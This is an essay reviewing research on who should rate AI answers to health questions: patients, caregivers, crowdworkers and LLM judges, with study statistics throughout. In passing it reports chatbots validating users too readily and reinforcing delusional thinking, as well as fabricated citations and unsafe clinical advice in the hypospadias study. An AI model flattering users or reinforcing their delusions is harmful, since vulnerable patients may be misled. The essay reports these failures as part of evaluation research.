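Better information is useful only if someone acts on it. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) tested this with 766 people starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer at a New York hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 441 of them to report 12 common symptoms through a website, during and between visits. The website emailed a nurse when a patient reported a severe or worsening symptom, and the oncologist saw a summary at each appointment.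 The other 325 received usual care and could discuss symptoms at visits or telephone in between.

Median survival was 31.2 months in the reporting group and 26.0 months with usual care. After adjustment for age, cancer type and other factors, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so the death rate at any given time was about 17% lower in the reporting group. The 95% confidence interval was 0.70 to 0.99, which makes the result only just statistically significant. The researchers designed the single-centre trial to measure quality of life and decided only later, but before looking at the data, to analyse survival.

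A larger trial did not repeat the survival result. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, assigned 52 oncology practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients with metastatic cancer. This time survival was the main outcome, and the hazard ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.17). The interval just reaches the 2017 estimate, so a benefit of that size is still possible, but the trial gives no reason to expect one.

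Patients who reported their symptoms also typically went 12.6 months before their physical function declined, compared with 8.5 months under usual care, and they averaged 1.02 emergency visits a year rather than 1.30. A German trial has since found similar benefits in metastatic breast cancer. *Providers’ perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring* describes the trial's design, with 924 patients at 52 centres and a phone call within 48 hours of any alert. According to Targeted Oncology (2026), fatigue was 5.4 points lower after six months, more than the smallest clinically important change.

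These trials are good evidence that patients notice things clinicians miss, and that reporting them early can spare patients some decline. They give less support to patients as judges of medical content, because the patients were reporting on their own bodies. A patient who says a paragraph frightened her is making a similar kind of report, but one who says a dose is safe is not. The trials also relied on clinicians to respond. In the 2017 trial, nurses answered 77% of alerts with a specific step, such as advice, medication or a change in the chemotherapy dose. The closest equivalent in rating AI answers would be for a patient to mark where an answer confused or upset her, and for a clinician to work out how to change it without making it unsafe.

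### Eleven autistic workers and a job coach

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) showed advice from the same chatbot to the autistic people it was meant for and to a professional who helps such people. Autism isn't an illness, and the participants asked about work rather than treatment, but they often had little other help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

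Eleven autistic adults brought their own questions about communication at work. Each had four conversations of up to ten minutes, alternating between the GPT-4 chatbot and a graduate student posing as a second chatbot. The researchers told participants that both were automated, so that nobody would soften their criticism to spare a person's feelings, and explained the deception afterwards. Nine of the eleven preferred GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its helpfulness at 5.75 on average and the student's at 4.2, and they also felt better understood by it. For the last five participants, the researchers matched the two for speed and length, and the gap in helpfulness ratings was wider, with GPT-4 at 5.67 and the student at 3.44.

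Participants liked the numbered steps, the privacy and the polite tone. They could prepare for a stressful conversation without anyone judging them for asking. Many had few other places to get help. Five said they had no resource to rely on for this kind of advice, and one described her husband's reactions as "pretty hurtful".

A counsellor and job coach who specialises in preparing neurodivergent people for work then spent 150 minutes reviewing the transcripts. The advice was often what she would say herself, and she praised a suggestion to keep written records during a dispute with a supervisor. But she found much of the rest hard to use or risky. "Start by being approachable" is only useful to a reader who knows what approachable looks like, and in many workplaces it means eye contact, which can be difficult for an autistic person. Advice to embrace one's unique qualities could backfire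 for someone whose qualities had already caused trouble at work. When participants asked how to request accommodations (adjustments to their job), the chatbot tended to answer as if the supervisor would agree, which left them with no plan for a refusal. In a simpler example from Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024), someone wanted to make friends, and the chatbot told them to walk up to people and start talking.

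The participants compared the chatbot with the student and with the help they had in daily life, which was often none. The counsellor compared it with the advice she would give in her own practice. The chatbot could easily have been better than what the participants had and worse than her advice, in which case both judgments were right.

The participants and the counsellor each noticed things the other was badly placed to see. The counsellor had seen what happens when a supervisor says no. The student often asked follow-up questions before giving advice, as a good coach would, and seven participants found this an obstacle. Four were uneasy that GPT-4 assumed their circumstances instead of asking, and two people had both complaints. Professionals writing a rubric might well give points for asking about missing context, as HealthBench's rubrics do, without noticing how tiring such questions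 can be to answer.

Jang and colleagues argue that if developers ask practitioners what counts as good, the interests of autistic users will lose priority, and that the reverse holds if they ask the users. They note that practitioners tend to encourage some conformity to workplace norms, which many autistic people experience as pressure to hide who they are. The worker should decide how much conformity a job is worth. But several of the counsellor's objections were not about conformity. Whether a script covers a refusal is a practical matter, and the participants might have agreed with her if someone had pointed out the gap. Dismissing her view because of her profession would also be a form of prejudice, a risk that *Mental Health Experts as Objects of Epistemic Injustice* raises in the case of autism.

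A better answer could keep the numbered steps and courteous tone and add what to do if the supervisor refuses. Participants could rate that version, which neither they nor the counsellor had seen. The study, with eleven participants and one counsellor, is too small to show how common such disagreements are. Nobody checked how the advice worked out.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some of the same appeal in a larger group. Their paper, *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. Many used ChatGPT to get started on tasks, to calm down or to translate between their own way of communicating and other people's. Some felt understood when they recognised their own style in its replies. The researchers also found risks, including reinforced delusional thinking, which the person affected may notice only after everyone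 else has.

### Patients differ from one another

Developers who ask patients to judge answers also have to choose which patients to ask. HopeBot, a voice chatbot built on GPT-4o, takes people through the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question screen for depression. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), 132 adults in the UK and China tried it, and 115 said they would use it again or recommend it. The 26 who had used mental health services before were less willing to do so, with odds about a fifth of the others' (odds ratio 0.22). They also found its recommendations less helpful, but rated its voice and its handling of sensitive topics about the same as the others did.

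The researchers suggest that people who have had professional help hold a chatbot to a higher standard. That is plausible, and it would make experienced patients useful raters, since they can tell generic advice from the kind that helped them. But they may also be harder to please because they have had worse experiences of care. The finding is fragile because only 17 people in the study did not express willingness, the p-value of 0.0497 was just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested many other differences.

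The sample is a more basic problem. On the self-completed questionnaire, 93 of the 132 participants had minimal or mild symptoms and only 14 had moderately severe or severe ones. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Their average rating mostly reflects the views of well-educated people who were not very depressed, but a developer could still describe it as feedback from users of a depression chatbot.

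The same person may also want different things at different times. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people with eating disorders two chatbots for ten days each, with a break in between. One spoke as someone who had recovered and told short stories about its supposed recovery. The other offered similar guidance as a lay mentor with no history of an eating disorder. Participants felt a stronger emotional bond with the "recovered" chatbot, but that alone didn't make them trust its advice. They trusted specific advice they could act on. Their preferences varied with the situation, and many saw the two chatbots as complementary.

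If a person prefers a story of recovery on a bad evening and a concrete plan the next morning, her two ratings cancel out in the preference data. A reward model trained without the time or her mood will then score the two answers as if she had no preference. Recording what she needed when she gave each rating would keep both preferences in the data.

Not all patients favor answers that agree with them. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Reddit users praised ChatGPT as a place to talk without judgment, but some also complained that it validated them too readily. A panel of only grateful users would miss that complaint.

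### Recruiting people who are ill

Developers say far more about physicians than about patients. OpenAI and Meta announce how many physicians helped with their health models but give no comparable figure for patients. Anthropic's work with the International Association for Suicide Prevention includes people with lived experience, but for guidance, not to rate answers. Few developers seem to recruit patients as raters specifically for their experience as patients.

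Part of the reason may be that ill people are harder to recruit responsibly. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might have to read dozens of messages about weight and purging. Choi and colleagues cite research which found that many recovered people who mentored others with eating disorders had more symptoms during or after the programme, even when they had been in recovery for over a year. The risk to raters is probably smaller because rating doesn't involve a relationship, but a rater may see far more distressing material in an afternoon than a mentor would. The mentoring programmes responded with training, supervision and clear limits on the role. A developer could do the same, and could also let raters skip a topic or stop without losing pay.

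Before they consent, raters should know that a company will train a product on their judgments and that their explanations may reveal details of their health. University College London put the HopeBot study through its review for high-risk research before anyone took part, but a company that hires raters as contractors may face no equivalent check. Consent at the start isn't enough, because someone who agrees while well may be unable to judge the risk during a relapse.

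It is also hard to decide how much to pay patients. Jang and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card for a 90-minute session, or about $13 an hour, for knowledge that no other rater had. Paying patients much less than clinicians suggests that lived experience is worth less. But a high fee could tempt someone short of money to keep reading material that makes them worse, and earnings can affect some disability benefits. Paying for time rather than for each answer at least removes the incentive to rate another answer despite distress.

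Studies of patients can easily lose the sickest participants. The HopeBot study enrolled 191 people and excluded 59, including 32 who had completed less than 80% of the questionnaire. The survey took about 35 minutes and followed a 25-minute conversation. Some of the 32 may have been bored, but depression also makes it hard to concentrate and finish things, so a rule meant to remove careless raters could also remove the most depressed ones.

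Shorter tasks may help. In the 2025 cancer trial by Basch and colleagues, people with metastatic disease completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys (20,565 of 22,486). In the 2017 trial, 30% of participants had little experience with computers. Seriously ill people can therefore answer a few regular questions. However, these patients had agreed to take part, and their answers could lead a nurse to call them, which is a better reason to reply than improving a company's model. A developer could come closer to those conditions by asking one or two questions about an AI answer the patient had needed, and by passing any worrying reply to a clinician. People with advanced dementia or in acute psychosis would still be missing, because even a short question may be too much for them.

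## The case for caregivers

Young children can't rate AI answers, and neither can many people with advanced dementia or in an acute crisis. A developer who collects ratings only from patients will hear nothing from the people who depend most on others. A parent, spouse or adult child usually stands in for them.

Caregivers know the patient's history and values, and they often type the question themselves. When a mother asks a chatbot about her toddler's operation, an explanation she misunderstands has failed, even if a surgeon would rate it highly. She also has to act on the advice when she changes the dressing or decides at night whether a fever justifies a trip to hospital, and she can tell whether the instructions are workable in a home with two other children.

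How far a caregiver can speak for a patient depends on why the patient can't. A person with dementia has made choices throughout their life, and in many countries whoever decides for them must try to decide as they would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) describes this standard, called substituted judgment, as a way of respecting the autonomy a person once had. A toddler has no earlier wishes about surgery, so his parents can only judge what is good for him. A person in crisis may be well enough to rate an AI answer within weeks, and a developer who can wait should ask them then.

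### Parents and specialists rank the same answers

Hypospadias is a birth condition in which the opening of a boy's urethra is not at the tip of the penis. Surgery is the only treatment, and parents have many questions before and after it. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 specialists and 36 caregivers at a hospital in Chengdu, China, judged AI answers to such questions. Most of the caregivers were mothers, and half of the boys were three and a half or younger.

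A separate group of 34 caregivers first chose ten questions from a bank of 40. Six of their ten carried a medium or high risk of harm if a chatbot got them wrong, compared with only eight of the full 40. Caregivers can therefore help a developer decide which questions to test as well as how to mark the answers.

In April 2025 the researchers put the ten questions to the free versions of five systems. For each criterion, raters ranked the five unlabelled answers to every question, giving 5 points to the best and 1 to the worst. The specialists ranked the answers on quality, relevance, applicability, reliability of sources, comprehensibility and actionability (whether a reader could act on the answer). The caregivers ranked them on comprehensibility, actionability, empathy and how well they addressed a parent's concerns.

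Eight clinicians then checked all 50 answers for safety, and two reviewers checked whether the cited references existed. In the table's severity score, each severe flag counts for 3 points, each moderate flag for 2 and each mild flag for 1.

| System | Specialists' median | Caregivers' median | Severe flags | Severity score | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
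| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 33% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 33 | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 15% |
| OpenEvidence | 2 | 2 | 5 | 58 | 0% |

The two groups' overall rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the rank orders are identical and −1 means one reverses the other. With only five systems to rank, the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.00). Readers can reproduce the 0.89 from the two columns of medians in the table alone, so it contains little information. It means that specialists and parents broadly agreed about which systems were best and worst, but it can't show whether a surgeon and a mother would choose the same answer to a particular question.

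The specialists also agreed with one another more than the caregivers did. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the order) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.68 for the specialists and 0.54 for the caregivers.

Specialists and caregivers differed mainly on ChatGPT-4o. Specialists gave it a middling 3 for quality, while caregivers gave it 2.5 for empathy and 2 for addressing their concerns. On the three riskiest questions, specialists gave both ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek 3, but caregivers gave DeepSeek 4 and ChatGPT-4o 2. This gap probably arose partly because the groups used some different criteria. A surgeon ranking the reliability of sources and a mother ranking empathy can give different scores without disagreeing. Where both groups used the same criterion, the reported medians were close. Both gave DeepSeek 4 for comprehensibility and 4 for actionability, while OpenEvidence got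 1 from specialists and 2 from caregivers for comprehensibility. Caregivers asked to explain their rankings most often mentioned the level of detail and how easy an answer was to understand.

The safety check found problems that checking the references would have missed. All 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real, yet it received five of the nine severe flags. It recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, against European guidelines. When asked about a boy who had trouble urinating after the operation, it listed possible causes in academic style without warning that this could be an emergency. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references but received no severe flags. ChatGPT-4o suggested leaving a catheter in for about 24 weeks, although the guidelines describe a few weeks at most.

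Caregivers put the safest system first and the least safe one last. But their criteria did not include safety, and they may have marked OpenEvidence down because it was hard to read. A more direct test is needed to show whether lay raters can recognise danger.

### Relatives of people with dementia

Zeng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Role of the Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) in Alzheimer's Disease*, collected answers to 14 questions about the disease from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four neurologists. Five other neurologists and five relatives of patients rated all 112 answers on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the neurologists gave the models' answers 4.4 and the human answers 3.9, while the relatives gave both 3.9.

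The neurologists and relatives used different questionnaires, and only the neurologists rated accuracy. But both groups rated how easy the answers were to understand, and the difference appeared there too. Neurologists gave the models' answers 4.4 and their colleagues' answers 3.9, and some complained about their colleagues' jargon. Relatives gave the models 4.0 and the neurologists 3.9. The neurologists may have misjudged what would confuse a family. Zeng and colleagues suggest instead that the relatives lacked the medical knowledge to see how good the models' answers were, but this would explain a gap in accuracy ratings better than a gap in clarity ratings. Five relatives, three of them students, are too few to decide between these explanations or to show that relatives in general see no difference.

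Studies of tools for caregivers sometimes consult few caregivers. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared standard ChatGPT-4o with a version whose prompts included material on dementia care. Twelve people rated pairs of answers to caregivers' questions, with each person judging 14 or 18 of the 32 pairs. They rated the prompted version higher for relevance and practical advice, but their ratings for accuracy and safety did not differ significantly between the two versions.

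The article describes this as evidence of higher satisfaction among informal caregivers, but only two of the twelve raters were informal caregivers. An earlier summary by Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers*, lists ten professionals and two caregivers. One of the two may have had clinical training, since a comment attributed to her refers to her "nurse practitioner lens". The satisfaction result is also unclear. According to the text, the prompted version did significantly better, but its reported average is 4.58, compared with 5.44 for the ordinary version.

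The interviews are more useful. A physician wanted the answers to mention social workers and treatment for the caregiver's own anxiety or depression, and a nurse practitioner wanted them to include the rest of the care team. A rubric written by these professionals would have rewarded longer answers, but one of the two caregivers said, "The volume of words needs to be cut down." One caregiver can't speak for all caregivers, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a clinical view of what caregivers need.

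### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

A caregiver's rating can stand in for the patient's only if the caregiver knows what the patient would have said. Researchers have tested something close to this for decades with surrogates, people who make medical decisions for patients who can't. They describe a situation, ask patients which treatment they would want, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

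More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong life, such as restarting the heart of someone in a coma. Predicting which of two explanations of insulin a wife would prefer could be easier or harder. The studies still test the assumption behind proxy ratings, that being close to someone makes you a reliable judge of what they want.

Raw accuracy can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices when most patients choose the same thing, just as raw agreement can overstate the reliability of raters. In a later study of imagined strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 pairs. Only five patients refused the drug, and surrogates predicted one of those refusals. Across four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, but kappa ranged from −0.02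 to 0.18, which is close to chance.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) showed in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that a crude rule could predict patients' treatment choices about as accurately as surrogates. The rule assumed that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. This is a problem for proxy ratings because developers rely on caregivers to know what a particular person would want. A caregiver who guesses what most people would want will usually be right, but will be wrong about a patient whose wishes are unusual. Clinicians are not an obvious improvement, since several studies cited in the same article found that physicians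 predicted patients' choices less accurately than surrogates did.

Later findings differ only slightly. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment. They also found mixed evidence on whether talking about end-of-life care improves accuracy. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed this care in detail, but a study of 2,750 pairs found no fewer errors after such conversations. Several studies found that surrogates knew which values mattered to a relative with dementia but underestimated how much they mattered. These values included having a social life and not being a burden.

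Relatives also tend to overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over, more than 80% of whom believed they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. The share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On 11 questions with a four-point scale of importance, they matched their partner's exact answer 5.1 times on average, and correctly predicted whether their partner would rate the item as important or unimportant 8.6 times. This suggests asking caregivers which of two AI answers the patient would prefer, rather than how strongly.

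Some caregivers decide according to the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom had done this. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), about 30% of patients change their treatment preferences in unpredictable ways, so a caregiver who accurately remembers what a patient once said can still be wrong about what the patient wants now.

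### Symptoms and quality of life

Caregivers report visible problems better than feelings. Kroenke, Stump and Monahan (2022), in *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports*, gave the same questionnaires to 188 older patients and their caregivers. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.58 for pain, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.25 for depression. The group averages were still nearly the same (for depression, 5.0 from patients and 5.2 from caregivers) because individual errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

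If the same holds for AI answers, caregivers could help a developer compare two chatbots across many patients, but they would be less reliable at judging which answer suits a particular patient. They would be least reliable at judging whether an answer left the patient anxious, which is one of the main things a developer would want to ask them.

Caregivers also tended to report too little when the patient's own scores were bad, and too much when they found caring hard. So a husband might judge that an answer would distress his wife partly because he is exhausted. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because caregivers can err in either direction. In *Self and proxy symptom reporting in glioma patient-caregiver dyads*, a study of people with a type of brain tumour, 22% of caregivers overestimated overall symptom severity and 13% underestimated it.

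When nobody can ask the patient, the result can depend on who answers for them. *Symptom assessment in the dying* compared what professionals and relatives said about 637 people who had been in pain during their last week of life. Professionals reported complete relief for 538 of them and relatives for 283. Agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.04), and the comparison can't show who was right.

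The wording of the question matters too. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies rated the patient's quality of life. Proxies usually gave lower ratings. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations when they gave their own view and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the patient would. Few of the studies used both wordings, so other differences between studies may explain part of the change in the gap. Proxies may give lower ratings partly because people with dementia compare themselves with their peers, while relatives compare them with who they used to be.

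Developers should tell caregivers whether to give their own view ("Which answer is better for your father?") or the patient's ("Which answer would your father choose?"). Most of the dementia research asked something closer to the first question. Engel and colleagues also cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably, so a diagnosis alone doesn't justify asking a caregiver instead of the patient.

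### When the caregiver needs help too

Caregivers also use chatbots for themselves. One test question in the study by Zhou and colleagues comes from someone who is overwhelmed by caring for her children and her father at home and asks how to take care of herself as well. Nobody is better placed to judge whether the answer helped her, and she may also be vulnerable. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports on a review covering 2,854 surrogates, which found that making treatment decisions for someone else often harms people emotionally for months and sometimes years.

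Her needs and her father's can conflict. Suppose he has early dementia and wants to stay in the house, and she hasn't slept properly for weeks. One answer tells her that moving him into a care home is a reasonable choice and that she needn't feel guilty. Another explains how to arrange a home aide and a few days of respite care so that he can stay. She might well prefer the first, which is a legitimate judgment about her own needs. But if the developer records it as a proxy rating, the data will wrongly show that her father prefers the answer supporting a care home.

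A caregiver may be mistaken about what the patient wants. In a Hong Kong study included in the review by Clayton and colleagues, caregivers correctly predicted an older relative's preference about residential care in 79.5% of cases when the relative had no cognitive impairment, but in only 62.5% when the relative was impaired.

Caregivers and patients can also want different things kept private. Zhou and colleagues note that a caregiver may want to hide burnout from the doctor, while a person with dementia may want to limit what their adult children can see. If a daughter asks a shared chatbot what her father has told it, she may rate a full reply highly, while he may see it as a betrayal.

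A developer could reduce the confusion by asking the daughter two separate questions, which answer helps her more and which her father would choose, and storing the replies as different kinds of data. If her father can still follow the answers, the developer should ask him the second question instead. When the replies conflict, neither answer is good enough. A better one would take the daughter's exhaustion seriously, explain respite care and suggest asking her father what he would accept if she could no longer manage alone.

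## The case for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can supply thousands of ratings within days, which is hard to arrange with patients, caregivers or clinicians. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling opinions in text, crowdworkers finished each round within two days, while students needed several weeks. The 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) spent 919 hours over five months writing 3,108 rubrics. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because writing a rubric takes more thought than labelling a sentence, but few developers can wait five months to test each new model.

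Crowdworkers also cost far less. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of models' triage advice, US physicians earned $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. The nurses and doctor in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) earned $50 for about an hour's work. Crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) earned $12 an hour, the rate recommended on the platform Prolific. Before fees, $200 would therefore pay one US physician or 16 crowdworkers for an hour.

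Numbers can make up for inconsistency. If a single rater's marks have a given ICC, the average of *k* raters has

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a single-rater ICC of 0.27 across all scales. If crowdworkers were much less consistent, with a single-rater ICC of only 0.10, the average of 16 crowdworkers' ratings would still have an ICC of 0.64, although averaging can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

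Crowdworkers are much cheaper than physicians, even when discarded work more than doubles their price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), where people judged whether "they" in a passage meant one person or several, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Students recruited locally cost $68.75.

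A developer can also choose crowdworkers who resemble the public. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) used Prolific to screen a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and paid each person £0.15 for a one-minute questionnaire. No panel of physicians could match the public in education. But people who sign up for online studies probably read and type more easily than average, and matching them on age or ethnicity doesn't change that.

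Most people who use a health chatbot have no medical training, and crowdworkers read its answers much as they do. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) divided the work on that basis. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers to 30 posts from a medical forum. The physicians judged accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, among other things, while the lay raters judged how easy an answer was to understand, whether they could act on it and whether they trusted it. Lay raters are a good source on whether an answer is easy to understand and act on. Their trust ratings are harder to interpret, because people can trust a wrong answer.

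Finally, using crowdworkers can spare sick people the strain of reading distressing messages, but only if the crowdworkers themselves are well. Many are or have been patients, like the 211 people whom Beikzadeh and colleagues recruited through Prolific. A developer that doesn't ask crowdworkers about their health may show distressing messages to the people it meant to protect, without the warnings and support it would have offered them as patients.

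### Experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well crowdworkers judge support for someone with a personal problem. The study used 50 text conversations from each of four collections. Each collection had its own framework, a set of questions for raters.

| Collection | Conversations | Questions | Crowdworkers per conversation |
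|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers discussing a difficult feeling | 3, on a 5-point scale | 2 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | 3, on a 3-point scale | 1, trained for up to an hour |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation and a written reply | 9, on a 7-point scale | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | 6, on a 5-point scale | 2 to 11 |

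People, not AI systems, wrote all the supportive replies. Three experts each gave 1,050 marks, one for every question about every conversation. They were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar whom one of the professors had trained, and all three co-wrote the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave 1,050 marks each, and the crowdworkers gave 2,844 in total.

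The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between marks of 1 and 5 therefore counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. The table gives the median agreement for the three pairs of experts, then shows how well Gemini's marks and the crowdworkers' average marks agreed with the experts' median mark.

| What raters judged | Between experts | Experts and LLM | Experts and crowd |
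|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort put into the reply | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six questions) | 0.55–0.65 | 0.45–0.63 | 0.14–0.20 |
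| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Understanding of feelings (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating an understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

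Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. Gemini matched the experts more closely than the crowdworkers did on 18 questions. Gemini was compared with the median of three experts, which is a steadier target than any one expert, so its 0.60 doesn't mean it is better than an expert.

Experts agreed most on qualities they could see directly in the text, such as whether a reply asks the person to say more or gives advice. They agreed less on whether a reply communicates understanding, because a rater has to infer what the writer grasped and how the reader would take it. Effort seems to be an exception, since it isn't visible in the text, but raters may have used length as a clue. Agreement on fluency may have been low only because most replies were readable, which left little difference to agree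 about.

Crowdworkers gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. In one conversation, a supporter said that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker marked it as validating. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the same reply. No two experts split in this way, but each conversation had up to 11 crowdworkers, so there were more chances for one of them to disagree with the experts.

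Crowdworkers' generous scoring matters less for preference data than these figures suggest. If an expert scores two answers 2 and 4 and a crowdworker scores them 3 and 5, weighted kappa counts two disagreements, yet both raters prefer the same answer. Mistaking dismissal for validation is more serious because it can reverse the preference. Averaging crowdworkers' scores did not close the gap with the experts, but most averages came from only a few people, so the study doesn't show how closely an average of 16 crowdworkers would match them.

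### Whose judgment an LLM judge imitates

If an LLM judge matches experts better than crowdworkers do, a developer may see little reason to hire the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers now also cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts the cost of annotating an example at about £0.41 for three crowdworkers, $0.36 for an expensive commercial model and at most $0.0025 for a model that researchers run themselves.

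But someone has to give an LLM judge its standard. Kumar and colleagues gave theirs a long guide to empathic communication, based on their own reading of the research, and three examples with experts' scores. The guide advises supporters to acknowledge feelings before solving problems and to ask permission before giving advice. It criticises a supporter for asking an overwhelmed person whether they have contacted a therapist, a question a psychiatrist might want asked. The judge's agreement with the experts therefore shows that it can apply their idea of a good reply, but not that the idea suits a patient.

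Clinicians would not apply a single standard either. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, largely because the answers did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both could see whether the reminder was there, but they disagreed about whether it was necessary. An LLM judge trained on the first psychiatrist's marks would reject many answers that a judge trained on the second's would accept, and users would not know which psychiatrist had set the rule.

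Most of the crowdworkers also received the questions with little or no training, while the LLMs received the guide. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers tend not to read complex instructions, so the guide might not have helped them much. In *MentalHospital* (2026), however, a simulated clinic for testing AI in psychiatry, crowdworkers agreed with specialists more closely than a general-purpose LLM judge working from a rubric did (weighted kappa of 0.90 versus 0.68). The researchers found crowdworkers too costly to use at scale, so they trained small models on experts' preferences instead.

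LLM judges have their own weaknesses. In Kumar and colleagues' study, all three models did poorly at recognising replies that dismissed someone's emotions, one of the failures developers would most want to catch. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early judge of chatbots' responses to suicidal users that was more lenient than clinicians, who rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, while the judge never used that rating. Matthew Groh, who worked on the empathy study, says in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that models still need to learn "appropriate confrontation" from human experts.

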